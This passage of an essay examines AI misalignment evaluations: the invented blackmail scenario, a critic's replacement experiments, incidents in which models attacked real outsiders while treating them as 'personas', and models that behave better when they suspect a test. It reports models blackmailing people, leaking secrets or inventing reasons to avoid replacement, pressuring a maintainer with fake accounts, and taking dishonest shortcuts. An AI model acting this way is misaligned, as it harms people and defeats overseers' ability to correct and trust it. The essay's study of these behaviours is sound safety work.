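Kutasov and colleagues partly answer the second explanation. When they continued training their models with rewards for good behavior, misalignment kept falling, even in a model that had received no special documents. But they used only training exercises designed to make the model harmless, so the result doesn't rule out that exercises in programming or other skills increase misalignment.

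### Tests that read like short stories

The blackmail test is itself fiction, since Anthropic invented the company, the executive and the affair. The playwright Anton Chekhov advised that a gun on the wall in the first act should go off later, and an affair that an AI discovers just before its own shutdown looks like such a gun. A model that has read many stories might use the secret because the plot seems to call for it. Kutasov and colleagues accept much of this, writing that Claude treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story.

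If so, the test could show that a model is good at finishing thrillers, but little about what it would do in an office. *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, by thezvi, discusses an argument about this between Anthropic and the pseudonymous critic Nostalgebraist. Nostalgebraist objected less to the tests being unrealistic than to the lack of an explanation of how real events could put a model in a similar position. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger agreed that the tests were unrealistic, but replied that Claude shouldn't blackmail anyone even in such a situation.

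Hubinger's reply sets a reasonable standard for Claude, but it doesn't show how often a model would misbehave at work. The critic's experiments are more helpful. They changed the scenario so that a company was merely replacing Claude Opus 4 with a competitor's model in one of its products, and they made the employees more professional. In 30 runs of three versions, Claude blackmailed someone only once, but it accepted the change in only about half of the runs. In others it leaked the affair to colleagues or invented technical reasons to keep itself in use.

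The critic then removed a sentence from Claude's instructions that told it to consider what its situation meant for its ability to pursue its goals. In ten runs of one version, Claude no longer tried to save itself. But removing the same sentence from Anthropic's original scenario did not stop the blackmail. These experiments were small and informal, but they suggest that the misbehavior doesn't require a lurid plot and that a few words can trigger it. An employer could easily include such a sentence in ordinary instructions.

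*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* offers another reason to take these tests seriously, arguing that an invented situation reveals what the model expects its assistant character to do there. If an assistant in real use is also a character that the model simulates, then it is not very reassuring that the model was only playing a part in the test. The part may be different in real use, but developers need to know what triggers the change.

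### Mistaking real people for characters

A model that behaves badly only in fiction would still be dangerous if it mistook reality for fiction. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during hacking tests. The instructions said that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error gave them internet access.

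The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026. During a hacking test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a software project run by people outside the test. It also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. In its reasoning, it called its targets "personas" and treated them as part of the exercise.

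Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether that belief explained the attack. They replayed the incident in a safe simulation, with as many as 16 pieces of information added to the model's notes indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider. With more of this information, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

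So the belief that the people were fictional may have been more of an excuse than a cause. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. But the replays were simulations, and a model that noticed this could have had a reason to carry on. The researchers excluded GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, from this part of the study because it noticed the simulation too often. They recommend that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation.

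### When a model suspects a test

Suspicion can also make a model behave better. A model that thinks the people around it are imaginary may harm them as part of its role, but one that thinks its conduct is being graded may avoid harm for that reason. In Järviniemi and colleagues' replays, models that suspected their alignment was being tested generally did not attack.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports a simple experiment on this. Claude Fable 5.2 took a dishonest shortcut in 34% of its attempts at one task, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task measured agents' behavior. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and covered one task, but the change in the newer model is large.

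Such suspicion is now common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several properties that help people oversee AI were weakening. In 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reported similar behavior in a Chinese model, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which noted that a test scenario was probably fictional.

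A model can consider whether it is in a test without concluding that it is or changing its behavior. Anthropic examined this using tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43% of the records it audited for Mythos 5.2, it found strong signs that awareness of a test had affected a choice. But Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices became better or worse, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

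The 96% figure therefore casts doubt on good results as well as bad ones. A model might blackmail an executive because it thinks the executive is imaginary, or spare one because it suspects a test, and in either case it might treat a real executive differently. Testers can learn more by running the same task both with and without signs of a test, as peralice did.

### What a story can now predict

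A story about AI is still no evidence about AI in general, since its writer could have chosen the same plot whatever the facts. But if a company trains a model on many stories in which machines resist being switched off, that is a reason to check whether the model resists too. Someone who knew what Tice and colleagues' models had been trained on could have predicted that one of them would give far fewer misaligned answers than the others.

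Such a prediction is based on the presence of the stories in the training data and on experiments that test how such text affects models. The stories don't have to be realistic, because an absurd film plot could influence a model as much as a careful forecast. Neither would help predict the behavior of a machine that had never learned from human writing. Even for a language model, the prediction is uncertain, because later training can weaken the effect or reverse it, as happened with one of Tice and colleagues' models.

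Bostrom and Yudkowsky's objection to films that give machines human motives is weaker for AI models that learn from stories about AI. When Nostalgebraist told Claude Opus 4 in a test that another model would replace it, its written reasoning often expressed anguish and described the change as something like its own death. Whether or not Claude felt anything, a person who expected it to act like a frightened character would have predicted its behavior fairly well. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's objections to winnable fights and well-timed crises are unaffected, because although a model may learn from films how a cornered computer behaves, human victories on screen don't make a real AI easier to defeat or give people more warning.

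The research also gives critics a new argument against safety writers, that their warnings help produce the behavior they fear. Tice and colleagues' results lend this some support, since the filter that lowered the misalignment score removed discussion of AI risk as well as fiction. But ending the warnings would be a poor remedy, because most of the benefit came from adding aligned examples, which AI companies can supply themselves. With those examples added, the model also trained on the ordinary text about AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 4% for the model trained with that text filtered out.
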